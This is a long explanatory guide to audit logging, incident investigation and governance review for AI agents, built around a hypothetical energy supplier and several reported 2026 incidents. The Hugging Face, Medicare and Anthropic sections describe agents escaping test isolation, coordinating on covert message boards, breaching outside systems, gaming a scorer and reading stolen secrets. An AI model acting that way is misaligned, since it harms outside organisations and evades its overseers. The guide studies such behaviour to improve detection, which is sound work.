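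Recording each attempted request before the safety check makes it harder to log only the requests that turned out well. Kamimura's motivating example is Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to the draft, Grok produced millions of harmful images in January 2026 while xAI claimed that its moderation was working, and outsiders could not check how many requests it had refused.

Kamimura concedes that the proposed rule cannot detect a request that the service never logged, or one whose attempt and outcome somebody deleted together, because either would be missing from both sides of the equation. The rule alone would therefore not have exposed a provider that chose to leave requests out. An outside fingerprint with a record count would reveal the deletion, but not unlogged requests.

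To detect requests that never entered the log, the supplier needs a count from a different source. It could use the request count from the load balancer in front of its website, which works independently of the agent's software. It could also compare the number of emails in its trail with the number on the mail company's invoice, and its model calls with the provider's usage figures. If the mail company charged for 50 more emails than the trail contains, the agent or an employee may have bypassed the gateway.

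### A proposed format without official standing

Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* combines several of these protections in one format. Every record has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent and its version, the session, the type of action, the outcome and the fingerprint of the previous record. Each session has its own chain, which begins with a record of the agent's configuration and should end with a record of the session's fingerprint and the number of records.

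The August 2026 revision added a mandatory field that shows whether the service wrote the record before, during or after the action. Sharif explains that a log written entirely afterwards could satisfy the earlier version without providing any evidence that a policy check had stopped anything. The recorder fills in the new field itself, though, so software that wrote a record late could still label it "before" and pass the format's checks. A timestamp from an outside service could reveal the false label if the mail company's records showed that the email had gone out before that time.

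A log could follow the format and still not meet the supplier's needs. The policy identifier and the details of any human intervention are optional, so the log might not show whether the rule on approving emails was followed. The format also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records, so an investigator would need a separate store to learn who received the email. Because each session has its own chain, somebody could delete Marian Hobbs's entire session without breaking a link in any other. Sharif recommends storing the session fingerprints in a separate system, and the supplier should treat that as essential.

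The document is an Internet-Draft, the form in which people submit proposals to the IETF. The intended status on its cover, "Standards Track", is Sharif's own aim. The IETF's page for the first version lists it as an individual draft, with no intended status and no sign of consensus. Kumari (2014) explains in *Just because it's an ID doesn't mean anything... at all* that anyone can publish an Internet-Draft and that publication doesn't mean the IETF supports or plans anything. The current version expires on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif renews it, and according to its own notice, it should be cited only as work in progress.

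The Kamimura, Emirdag and *AGTP-LOG* documents are competing or overlapping drafts, and none is a standard. The SCITT architecture, on which Kamimura and Emirdag build, is further along. The IETF published it as RFC 9943 in June 2026. It describes how an outside service can register signed statements and return receipts that prove their inclusion in a log, but it doesn't specify what an AI audit record should contain. If a vendor tells the supplier that its product meets "the IETF standard for agent audit trails", the supplier should ask which document the vendor means.

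## Investigating an incident from the record

Forty days after Marian Hobbs received her email, Malcolm Hobbs complains to the energy supplier. A man he barely knows has quoted one of his payments to him, and Malcolm believes the support agent emailed his account history to another customer. The supplier gives the complaint to Nadia Brook, an investigator who did not help build the agent. She has to find the few relevant requests in an audit trail that covers hundreds of thousands.

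### Seven steps

1. Preserve the records. The investigator suspends deletion in every store, asks outside companies to do the same, and works on a copy whose fingerprint she has noted. She does this before anyone repairs the system, because a restart or rebuild can destroy evidence.
2. Fix the time window. It starts at the last moment when everything was demonstrably normal. It ends now, not at the moment of discovery, since the incident may still be going on. All times go into one time zone, with a note of how far each clock may be wrong.
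3. Find the first abnormal event. Alerts and complaints usually come late. The investigator works backwards from them to the earliest record that differs from normal operation.
4. Follow identifiers outward. She searches other traces and systems for the account numbers, credentials, machine names and fingerprints in that event. Any new identifiers join the list, and she stops when a round of searching finds nothing new.
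5. Test rival explanations. For each explanation that fits the facts so far, she writes down what the record should contain if it is true, and then looks for it.
6. List what is undecidable. Each entry gives the question and the missing field, so that the supplier can add the field later.
7. Notify those affected. They need to know what happened, what remains unknown and what they can do about it.

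The last step, notifying the people affected, often has to come early, because someone whose password has leaked needs to change it right away and the law may set a deadline for the notice.

### The complaint about the email

Brook first suspends deletion. The text of both of Marian Hobbs's drafts still exists, because her request involved sending something outside the company. The supplier has already deleted the text of ordinary chat replies more than 30 days old, and the model provider's copies are probably gone too.

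The payment the man quoted entered Malcolm Hobbs's account 60 days before the complaint, so no earlier request could have revealed it. That leaves about 600,000 requests. Brook searches them for Hobbs's account number and finds it in two requests from other people.

One of the two requests is Marian Hobbs's. The other came five days earlier from Tom Reeve, who had moved into Malcolm Hobbs's old flat and asked in the chat what he owed. The first abnormal event is the service's search by address, which retrieved both Reeve's account and Malcolm Hobbs's. The output check found both account numbers in the reply and recorded them, but allowed the reply because the `own-data-only` rule covered only emails.

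Brook now has several explanations to compare.

| Explanation | What the record should contain if it is true | What Brook finds |
|---|---|---|
| The blocked draft went out anyway | A sent email with the fingerprint 7c1e… | None, in the trail or in the mail service's own list |
| The approved email contained his payments | His payments in the stored text of email-2 | Only Marian Hobbs's payments, in text that matches the fingerprint b94d… |
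| Another request disclosed them | His account number in a reply to somebody else | The chat reply to Tom Reeve |
| An employee looked them up | An entry in the customer database's access log | No staff access during the 60 days |
| The man learned of the payment elsewhere | Nothing | Nothing, which neither supports nor excludes it |

Malcolm Hobbs is therefore wrong about the email but right that the agent disclosed his data. The record shows that Tom Reeve received Hobbs's account number. Brook can't determine whether the reply also included Hobbs's payments, because the supplier deleted the text. Reeve may have a screenshot, but Brook can't check it against the reply's fingerprint, because the supplier also deleted the random value used to compute the fingerprint.

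If the investigator had stopped at Marian Hobbs's trace, she would have told Malcolm Hobbs that nothing had leaked. She finds the second request by following the account number, then checks how far the problem extends by searching for every chat reply in which the output check found an account number that was not the customer's own. If there are 11 more, the supplier has 12 disclosures to report to the people concerned. It also has to extend a rule to chat replies.

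### The signals before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The technical report OpenAI published in August gives enough dates to compare what the company's records contained with what its staff did.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they used an internal store of software packages as a message board and found a way onto the internet.

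To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without its products' safeguards, such as filters for dangerous requests and automatic review of risky actions. The incident therefore does not show how a production pipeline would perform. OpenAI says automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked, but it bases this on experiments that it ran itself after the incident and calls preliminary.

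| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no wider response at the time |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
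| 5 July | An alert followed a crash of the package store | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no alert of its own from these days | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
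| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package store | Responders began stopping the tests that day |
| 20 July | Identifiers in the two companies' records matched | OpenAI informed Hugging Face, and announced its involvement the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points to two warnings, one more than six weeks before the intrusion and the other two weeks before. No one connected them. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July were unaware of the board and its significance.

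A company can link its incidents the way it links spans. If each alert has a record that names the systems, accounts and test involved, a responder can search for earlier alerts with the same names. On 5 July, a search for the package store would have found the alert from eight days earlier, if the responders had written down what they learned.

The response on 5 July also shows what can happen when investigators start from the visible failure. The repair dealt with the damage behind the crash, but agents had been writing files to the store since at least 20 April, and the first message to other agents dates from 12 May. The rebuild cleared the message board, though no one in charge had understood what it was for, and by 8 July agents had set up another.

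### How two companies found that they had the same incident

OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated separately until 20 July. Their records had no shared trace identifier, so linking them depended on three other identifiers.

The first was a set of login credentials for Hugging Face, in files the agents had stored in an account with an outside company. OpenAI's responders preserved those files. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion into its own systems.

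Hugging Face's investigation supplied the other two matches, which were the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account.

One match could have been a coincidence, since the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public places, where an unrelated attacker could have found them too. The name of an internal OpenAI machine is much harder to explain that way, and three matches together are unlikely to be a coincidence. This is step 4 of the procedure, applied across two organisations. It worked because each had kept identifiers that had no special significance to it alone.

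A routine check might have shortened the three-day delay before the match. On 17 July, OpenAI asked whether it had been a victim, and it had no reason then to suspect its own agents. Whenever another organisation announces an intrusion, a company that runs agents with internet access could also check whether its own agents were responsible by searching their records for that organisation's name and addresses.

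### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine some of the records. Two came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their findings and, in unusual detail, the weaknesses of their data.

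They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. From these they concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that can miss agents whose part in it looked different. For the third visit, it supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, selected because the agent had interacted with the board.

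To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. The results suggested that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the board's messages. The supplier could run the same test by drawing 100 emails from the mail company's list and looking for the trace behind each.

The investigators also had to reconstruct the order of events, because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They estimated those times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them. A timestamp on every span would have made this work unnecessary.

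Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, often millions of tokens long, so AI agents did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues describe these tools as often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The tools also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make that agent's conduct seem more innocent than it was.

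The tools also lacked independence, because they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but doubt they would have detected it. They tried to check the results by hand, but this was hard because the tools had written more than a thousand pages. Even so, they think nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without such help.

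The investigators' data also had gaps. Some agents communicated through other channels, and most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. The investigators estimate that roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were false in places. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents became able to alter it. The investigators saw no successful changes but could not rule them out.

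Fortune (2026) criticises the terms of the investigation, including the six-day limit and the narrow scope, and asks why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs. The criticism of the scope is fair. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so OpenAI is the only source for the history of alerts above.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts they received covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They attribute the gap of just under 10% partly to resets of the agents' working environments, which wiped recent history. It's unclear how much of the missing activity OpenAI could have kept.

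### Two explanations of the same attack

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, since many already had a way to produce the answers and feared that the scorer would reject those answers. The difference is partly in emphasis, because OpenAI also reports that beliefs about the scorer led many agents to continue.

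A log of actions alone could not show whether the agents were looking for solutions or for details of the scorer, because they would search the same datasets in either case. The investigators could compare the two explanations only because the transcripts included the agents' reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder*, one of the schemas for action records, omits reasoning by design.

A model's reasoning is weaker evidence than its actions, and the supplier can answer most of its questions without it. Whether the email to Marian Hobbs complied with the approval rule, for example, doesn't depend on what the model was thinking. But without a record of the reasoning, the supplier may be unable to determine why an agent went far outside its task, so it could keep the reasoning in the locked store for a short period.

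### Incidents that came to light through later reviews

The Hugging Face intrusion damaged another company's systems badly enough for that company to notice. Other incidents have left no such sign.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

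| Event | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains access | 18 June (UTC) | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the access | By 12 August | 55 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia's security staff first see the email | 11 September | 1 |

The access took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in UTC. The procedure converts all times first because two organisations searching their logs for "19 June" in different time zones could miss each other's records.

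OpenAI found the access during a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Better monitoring might have shortened the 55 days before this discovery, but not the next 29, when the company had already documented the incident. During those 29 days, Services Australia could not repair the flaw or preserve its own logs because it didn't know it needed to.

The email then went to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody looked at it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the incident another week later. A company that has to notify another should find a named contact, phone as well as write, and record when somebody confirms receipt.

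OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records. OpenAI also offered to provide supporting evidence. The absence of patient data in the records is strong evidence if they include every response the portal sent to the agent, but much weaker if they include only the agent's commands. The recipient of such a notice should ask which records the sender examined and what those records would have shown if the agent had accessed patient data.

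OpenAI is still searching for further cases on a much larger scale, working back through its records month by month, and has notified more than 100 organisations, according to The News' *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. That article and Kitson (2026), *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, both report that the review covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Both are press accounts of OpenAI's own disclosure, and the 50 petabytes refer to the whole review rather than to the Medicare case.

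That is a million times the 50 GB that the energy supplier would accumulate in 180 days if it kept everything. At that size, the structure of the records largely determines how much computing a search takes. If every action has a field for the outside address it contacted, a simple query can list all the actions that reached a particular agency. If the address appears only in the text, software has to scan the text to find it.

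Anthropic also found its incidents by reviewing past records. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some dating from April, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The Next Web adds that Anthropic found the breaches through an audit of 141,006 evaluation runs, which it began after OpenAI's incident became public. The evidence had therefore been in Anthropic's records for up to three months before anyone looked for it.

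Wijk and colleagues cite an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

In the Hugging Face case, automated tools raised the alarms of 27 June and 19 July, both about agents acting outside their permitted limits, but neither alarm identified the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web argues that the two companies have found such breakouts only through manual audits and outside researchers. That is too strong for the Hugging Face case, but it fits the Medicare and Anthropic cases well.

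### How many false alarms a monitor produces

A retrospective review can tolerate many more false alarms than a live monitor, because nobody has to respond within minutes. Suppose a live monitor examines a million runs, 20 of which involve a serious violation, and detects 19 of the 20. This violation rate of one in 50,000 is hypothetical but plausible, since Anthropic's audit found one breached organisation for every 47,000 runs. The workload then depends almost entirely on how often the monitor flags a harmless run.

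| Harmless runs flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Staff time at 10 minutes an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% | 1,670 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.9% | 170 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 16% | 20 hours |

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, only about one in 530 of its alarms would be real. The supplier handles a million requests in 100 days, so it would get 100 false alarms a day and need more than two full-time reviewers.

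Raising the monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more violations. If reaching the bottom row of the table meant detecting only 12 of the 20 violations, the supplier would have a manageable workload but would miss the other eight.

A second check on the flagged runs can ease this trade-off. Suppose the first monitor flags 1% of harmless runs, and a second monitor examines only the flagged runs, clearing 99% of the harmless ones and keeping 90% of the real violations. About 100 false alarms and 17 real violations remain. This calculation assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both are language models that read the same text, a harmless run that misleads one will often mislead the other, and the improvement will be smaller.

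Grouping alarms helps when many agents misbehave together. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 10 false alarms in a test of 1,000 harmless runs, and rarely more than 20. If all 1,000 agents broke the rules and the monitor flagged only one in twenty, it would produce about 50 alarms. That total would be convincing even though no single alarm would be. More than 50 agents found the July message board within a few hours of its first message. At that detection rate, the chance of at least one alarm from 50 agents is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, if the detections are independent. When an agent acts alone, as in the Medicare case, there are no other agents whose alarms could make up for a missed detection.

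The supplier can avoid most of the problem by reserving urgent alerts for events that should never happen, such as an email sent without an approval record or a trace that begins in the mail service. Software can detect both from recorded fields without estimating anything, so nearly every alarm will indicate a real violation or a fault in the recording. Alarms that depend on a classifier's score can wait until the next working day, unless several come from the same agent or account.

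### OpenAI's notification goal and pause rule

Staff also need a rule for what to do after an alarm. On 27 June, staff investigated an alarm, traced it to real activity by agents, and let the run continue. OpenAI has since changed its escalation rules.

It now uses models to monitor the reasoning and actions of other models, and it wants to extend this to every workload in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.

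If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would stop a test if nobody responded to the alert.

Under the pause rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas before they needed one to stop it. The alarm of 27 June was not false, so under the new rule the run should have stopped, assuming that OpenAI would have classed the alarm as severe.

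A faster response on 19 July might have prevented agents from reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own systems at 14:43 UTC. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. If notification and the decision had each taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 13:03.

The rule's 30-minute goal for notification runs from when a monitor detects something, so it doesn't limit how long detection takes. In the Medicare case, detection took up to 55 days. The goal also covers only OpenAI's own staff, not the organisations that its agents may have harmed.

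False alarms can also cause unnecessary pauses. If a million runs produce 100 severe false alarms and staff can clear 90 of them in time, the company would pause harmless work 10 times. That may be acceptable for a research test, but for the supplier it would mean shutting down customer support every ten days, so it should pause only what the alarm concerns. If an email appears to have gone out without approval, the gateway can block the email tool while the agent continues to answer questions in the chat.

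### Whether the new monitoring would have given a day's warning

OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Agents set up the second message board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, and the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data came at 04:38 on 11 July. In the roughly 60 hours between, a monitor could plausibly have noticed agents communicating in secret and reaching the internet.

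The claim is harder to assess as a prediction about the next incident. OpenAI already knew about the July activity when it improved its methods for detecting this kind of behaviour, so finding that activity again is an easy test. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor, so it is unclear whether a page on 9 July would have been one of three that day, and useful, or one of 300, and of almost no use. Wijk and colleagues could not check the claim because OpenAI's remedies were outside their scope and they did not see its report before publication.

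A better test would mix many ordinary runs with incidents that were not used to develop the monitor. OpenAI could then publish how many incidents the monitor detected, how quickly it did so and how many false alarms it raised.

A day's warning would also have been shorter than the warnings OpenAI received, which were 14 days from the alarm of 27 June and six from the alarm of 5 July. Both times, staff looked into the alarm, and testing continued or soon resumed. The rule that unexplained activity must stop might therefore have helped more here than another alarm.

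## Using the record in governance review

Nadia Brook started from a complaint and looked for the requests that could explain it. A governance review starts without an incident and checks whether the supplier's controls work across many requests, including those that nobody has complained about. If the supplier had searched every week for chat replies in which the output check detected another customer's account number, it would have found the reply to Tom Reeve within days, while it still had the text.

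A reviewer should choose the questions, the period and the sampling method before looking at the results, because anyone who compares enough figures will find some that look alarming by chance. This doesn't apply to an investigator, who can follow any identifier that looks promising.

### What a review can compute

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, by policy version and reason code | Refusals ÷ requests judged under that version | It also changes when customers ask for different things |
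| Overturned refusals | Refusals reversed on appeal ÷ appeals | Most customers never appeal |
| Human overrides | Cases in which a person departs from the software's proposal ÷ cases sent to a person | A low rate may mean good proposals or careless approvers |
| Bypassed checks | Actions without a decision record from a required check ÷ actions that required one | The check may have run without leaving a record |
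| Unexplained gaps | Requests with no recorded outcome ÷ requests received | Requests that never entered the log are missing from both numbers |

The supplier refused 31,000 of its last million requests. Suppose customers appealed 620 of those refusals and the supplier reversed 93. The reversals are 15% of the appeals but only 0.3% of the refusals. Neither figure is the share of refusals that were wrong, because customers who appeal may have better cases than the rest, and many who were wrongly refused will not have appealed.

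Overrides are also hard to interpret. Ojewale and colleagues describe an invented hospital where an AI assistant drafts visit notes. After a series of missed follow-ups, the hospital needs to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts almost unedited. If Joan Pell approves 1,990 of 2,000 drafts, the drafts may be good, or she may have stopped reading them. The supplier could find out which by planting in her queue 20 drafts that contain another customer's payments and counting how many she rejects.

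The record of an override should include what the software proposed. Without this, a reviewer can count overrides but can't tell whether they made the result better or worse. The first version of Sharif's log format has an optional field for the proposal, alongside the reason for the override and an identifier for the person who made it.

To count bypassed checks, the reviewer needs a list of the checks that each kind of action requires. If the list has no entry for database searches, the reviewer will count no bypassed checks on searches, even though no check was run on the search that returned Malcolm Hobbs's account. The list therefore needs review whenever the agent gains a tool.

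### When a change in requests looks like a change in policy

Suppose the supplier replaces its policies, and the refusal rate rises from 2.0% in the ten days before the change to 3.7% in the ten days after. The supplier also raises its prices that week, and many more customers ask about their accounts. The higher refusal rate could then reflect the change in requests rather than much stricter policies.

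| Type of request | Old policies: requests | Refused | New policies: requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account questions | 20,000 | 1,600 (8.0%) | 50,000 | 3,500 (7.0%) |
| Other questions | 80,000 | 400 (0.5%) | 50,000 | 200 (0.4%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 (2.0%) | 100,000 | 3,700 (3.7%) |

The new policies refuse a smaller share of each type of request. The total rises only because account questions, which the service refuses far more often, have grown from a fifth of requests to half.

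To remove this effect, the reviewer can apply the new rates to the old mix, which gives 0.2 × 7.0% + 0.8 × 0.4% = 1.7%. If the mix of requests had not changed, the refusal rate would have fallen from 2.0% to 1.7%.

Comparing sets of policies within each request type works only if the service labels requests consistently and the mix within each type is stable. If account questions now include more requests for other people's accounts, that change still distorts the comparison. Random assignment is more reliable. The supplier can send a random half of requests to each set of policies over the same ten days, so that both get nearly the same mix. It shouldn't do this with a rule that protects customers' data if one version may be too weak. For such a rule, it can replay stored requests under both versions without acting on the results.

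### How many refusals to read

Somebody has to read a sample of refusals and decide whether each customer was entitled to what the service withheld, because refusal rates do not show whether individual refusals were right.

If 1% of refusals are wrongful, a random sample of 299 refusals has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrongful refusal. The calculation is the same as for sampled traces.

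| Share of refusals that are wrongful | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one | Reading time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |

Suppose the reviewer reads 299 refusals and finds nothing wrong. This is good evidence that fewer than 1% of the supplier's refusals are wrongful, but 1% of 31,000 is 310 customers. Even if the true share were exactly 1%, about one such sample in twenty would contain no wrongful refusals.

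The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every wrongful refusal. If she recognizes four in five, the chance of finding one falls from 95% to 91%. The refusal of Keith Lowry's request looks correct on the record. But if Edith Crane had given him written authority over her account and the supplier had failed to enter it, only a reviewer who checked the post would know that the refusal was wrong.

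Wrongful refusals may also be concentrated under one reason code. Suppose a code accounts for 300 of the 31,000 refusals, and half of those 300 are wrongful. A random sample of 299 from all refusals has a 23% chance of missing all 150. A reviewer who read just ten refusals with that code would almost certainly find a wrongful one. The supplier should therefore draw a few cases from every reason code as well as a larger sample from the whole.

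Even if a sample of refusals contains no errors, the service may also have delivered requests it should have refused. Finding those requires a separate sample of delivered requests. The supplier's retention plan keeps the text of ordinary chat replies for only 30 days, so the reviewer must draw that sample every month.

If the reviewer finds problems, she can estimate how common they are. Three wrongful refusals in 299 suggest a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 60 to 900 customers. The supplier would need a larger sample to narrow that range, but it can start correcting the cause of these three refusals straight away.

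### Joining requests to the approvals behind them

A review of requests can show that the service followed its policies, but not that anyone with authority had approved those policies or the model. Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail to document such approval. It records technical events, such as a new deployment or a changed prompt template, and three kinds of human decision. An approval authorizes an action, such as releasing a model to more users. A risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation, someone vouches for a statement, such as that an evaluation was complete.

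Each decision record lists the decision's owner, the reason, any conditions, and the model, dataset or deployment it covers. It also links to supporting documents, such as a risk assessment. Every event in the trail can include a `model_id`, `dataset_id` and `deployment_id`, so a reviewer can collect all the events for one deployment.

The supplier can connect this trail to its request records by adding the deployment identifier to every root span. Suppose Marian Hobbs's request has the deployment identifier `support-14`, and the lifecycle trail contains these entries.

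| Days before her request | Event | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Approval | The head of customer service approves the model for account questions, provided that a person approves every email with account data |
| 28 | Deployment | `support-14` goes live with version 4 of `own-data-only` and version 7 of `email-approval` |
| 10 | Risk waiver | The customer search may run without its usual check for 7 days, because the check keeps timing out |

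The reviewer then takes five steps.

1. Read the deployment identifier and the time from the root span.
2. Find the latest deployment or configuration event for `support-14` before that time. This gives the versions that should have been running.
3. Compare them with the versions in the request's own spans and decision records. A difference means that somebody changed the service without recording it.
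4. Find the approval, confirm that it came before the deployment, and check that the request met its conditions. Joan Pell's approval meets the condition here.
5. Find any waivers, and compare their expiry dates with the time of the request.

The fifth step reveals that the search ran without a check even though the waiver had expired three days before Marian Hobbs's request. A query for other searches since the expiry would show how many of the roughly 30,000 requests in those three days had the same problem. Finding this fault takes both the request records, which show the missing check, and the lifecycle trail, which shows that the waiver had properly expired.

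Software can make some of these comparisons in advance. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a profile for high-risk systems could require an approval before any deployment event. The supplier could also set up an alert for when a waiver has expired but the check has not resumed.

Part of the history belongs to the model's provider, which may not want to share it. For this case, the paper proposes signed pointers. The provider publishes a signed reference to an entry in its own log, with a few harmless details such as the model version and a fingerprint. The supplier stores the reference, and an auditor can later confirm that both companies are referring to the same model without seeing the training data.

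Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library as a proof of concept for the design. It records training runs and web requests, and lets staff enter approvals, waivers and attestations from the command line. They leave the study of how auditors and regulators would use such a trail to future research. The paper also states that replaying the trail's hash chain would reveal a truncated log, but without a record count kept outside the log, the latest waiver could go missing unnoticed.

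### Compliance evidence drawn from telemetry

Several products promise to turn telemetry into audit evidence automatically. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that adds governance data to OpenTelemetry traces. The platform labels records with the EU AI Act articles they may be relevant to and exports them as an evidence package with a fingerprint. It also looks for model calls that ran without a safety check, which would help the supplier count bypassed checks.

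The paper's only demonstration, an invented loan-approval assistant, shows how the platform's parts are meant to fit together. One check looks for attempts to manipulate the model, and another masks personal data. The platform then records the model call and passes the trace to a human reviewer. Naik and colleagues report no measurements, such as how many missing checks the platform finds or how often it raises a false alarm. They work at Algen.AI, apparently the platform's maker, and their favourable comparison with eight other products covers features rather than test results.

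In the example, the platform replaces email addresses with a label before the trace leaves the application. If the supplier used that setting, its evidence package could not show who received an email, so reviewers could not tell whether the rule on approvals had been followed.

*AI Trust OS* has more supporting evidence, though not much. Its developers ran it once, on 6 April 2026, on one company's workspace with eight connected services. The run produced 15 findings, four of them critical, and a compliance score of 61 out of 100. It found a customized model in production that was missing from the company's register of AI systems. It also scanned 2,847 traces and found unmasked personal data, including 43 email addresses and 112 full names.

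The findings are useful, but nobody knew in advance how many unregistered models or exposed names there were, so the test can't show how many the system missed. The paper also treats as validated a forecast that the score would rise to 84 after repairs, although it reports no repairs. It acknowledges that one workspace is too few to generalize from.

Some of the paper's claims conflict with its own test. It states that the system never takes in the contents of prompts, but software can't count names in traces without reading their text. It also states that the system writes its compliance documents only from checks that passed, but the summary in the test also used failed checks. The test's approach is much better, because a board that received a report based only on passed checks would never learn about the four critical findings.

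The evidence is also weakly protected. Each exported result has a fingerprint computed from its identifier, its status and the workspace identifier, so changing the description of a finding leaves the fingerprint unchanged. The calculation uses no secret key, so somebody who changed "fail" to "pass" could compute a new fingerprint to match.

A person who knows the law needs to check any labels that link records to laws. *AI Trust OS* counts personal data in traces as a violation of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but that article is about human oversight. Naik and colleagues place legal conformity outside the scope of their platform, as any such tool should. Before buying a product, the supplier could test whether its evidence package is enough to decide if Marian Hobbs's request met each of the supplier's own four rules.

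### What EU law requires of logs

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has the most detailed general rules on AI logs. The rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that emails account histories would probably not count as high-risk, but a system the supplier used to assess the creditworthiness of customers in the EU probably would.

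Under the Act, a system's "provider" is whoever develops it and puts it into service under their own name. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can therefore be both the agent's provider and its deployer, with the duties of each.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
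| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them |

The European Commission's *Article 12* states that the logs are meant to provide traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires the logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring by the deployer. It lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those systems must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the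 result.

For every other high-risk system, the provider must decide which fields to log. Article 12 does not mention reason codes, policy versions or approvals, and it does not require logs to be protected from alteration. A lender could keep a log that arguably satisfied the article and still be unable to explain why it refused a loan, so the tests for undecidable rules are still needed.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs to be kept for at least six months. The period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Six months can be as long as 184 days, so a company that automatically deletes logs after 180 days would break the rule by a few days.

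According to the appliedAI Institute's guidance on the Act, a deployer must report a serious incident first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, the duties in Article 73 fall on the deployer. The deadline is shorter than 15 days for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause.

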